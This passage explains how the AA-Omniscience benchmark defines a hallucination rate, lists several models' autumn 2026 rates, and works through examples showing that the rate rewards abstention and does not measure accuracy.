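Developers' choices about abstention make a large difference in practice. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

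rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The table gives Artificial Analysis' figures from autumn 2026. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
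| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't measure knowledge. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. Another answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72, for a rate of 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. The second model guesses much less readily, but 29 percent of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 11 percent for the first.

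Real models show the same contrast. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't answer correctly.

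A model can hallucinate less without giving fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra may still have refused some questions it could have answered, if it made up for them by correctly answering others that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

The rate also counts errors with different causes together. A model can lower it by declining questions about unfamiliar names while still giving wrong answers about familiar ones. If refusal works in these models as it did in Llama, associated hallucinations may make up a large share of the errors that remain when the rate is very low.
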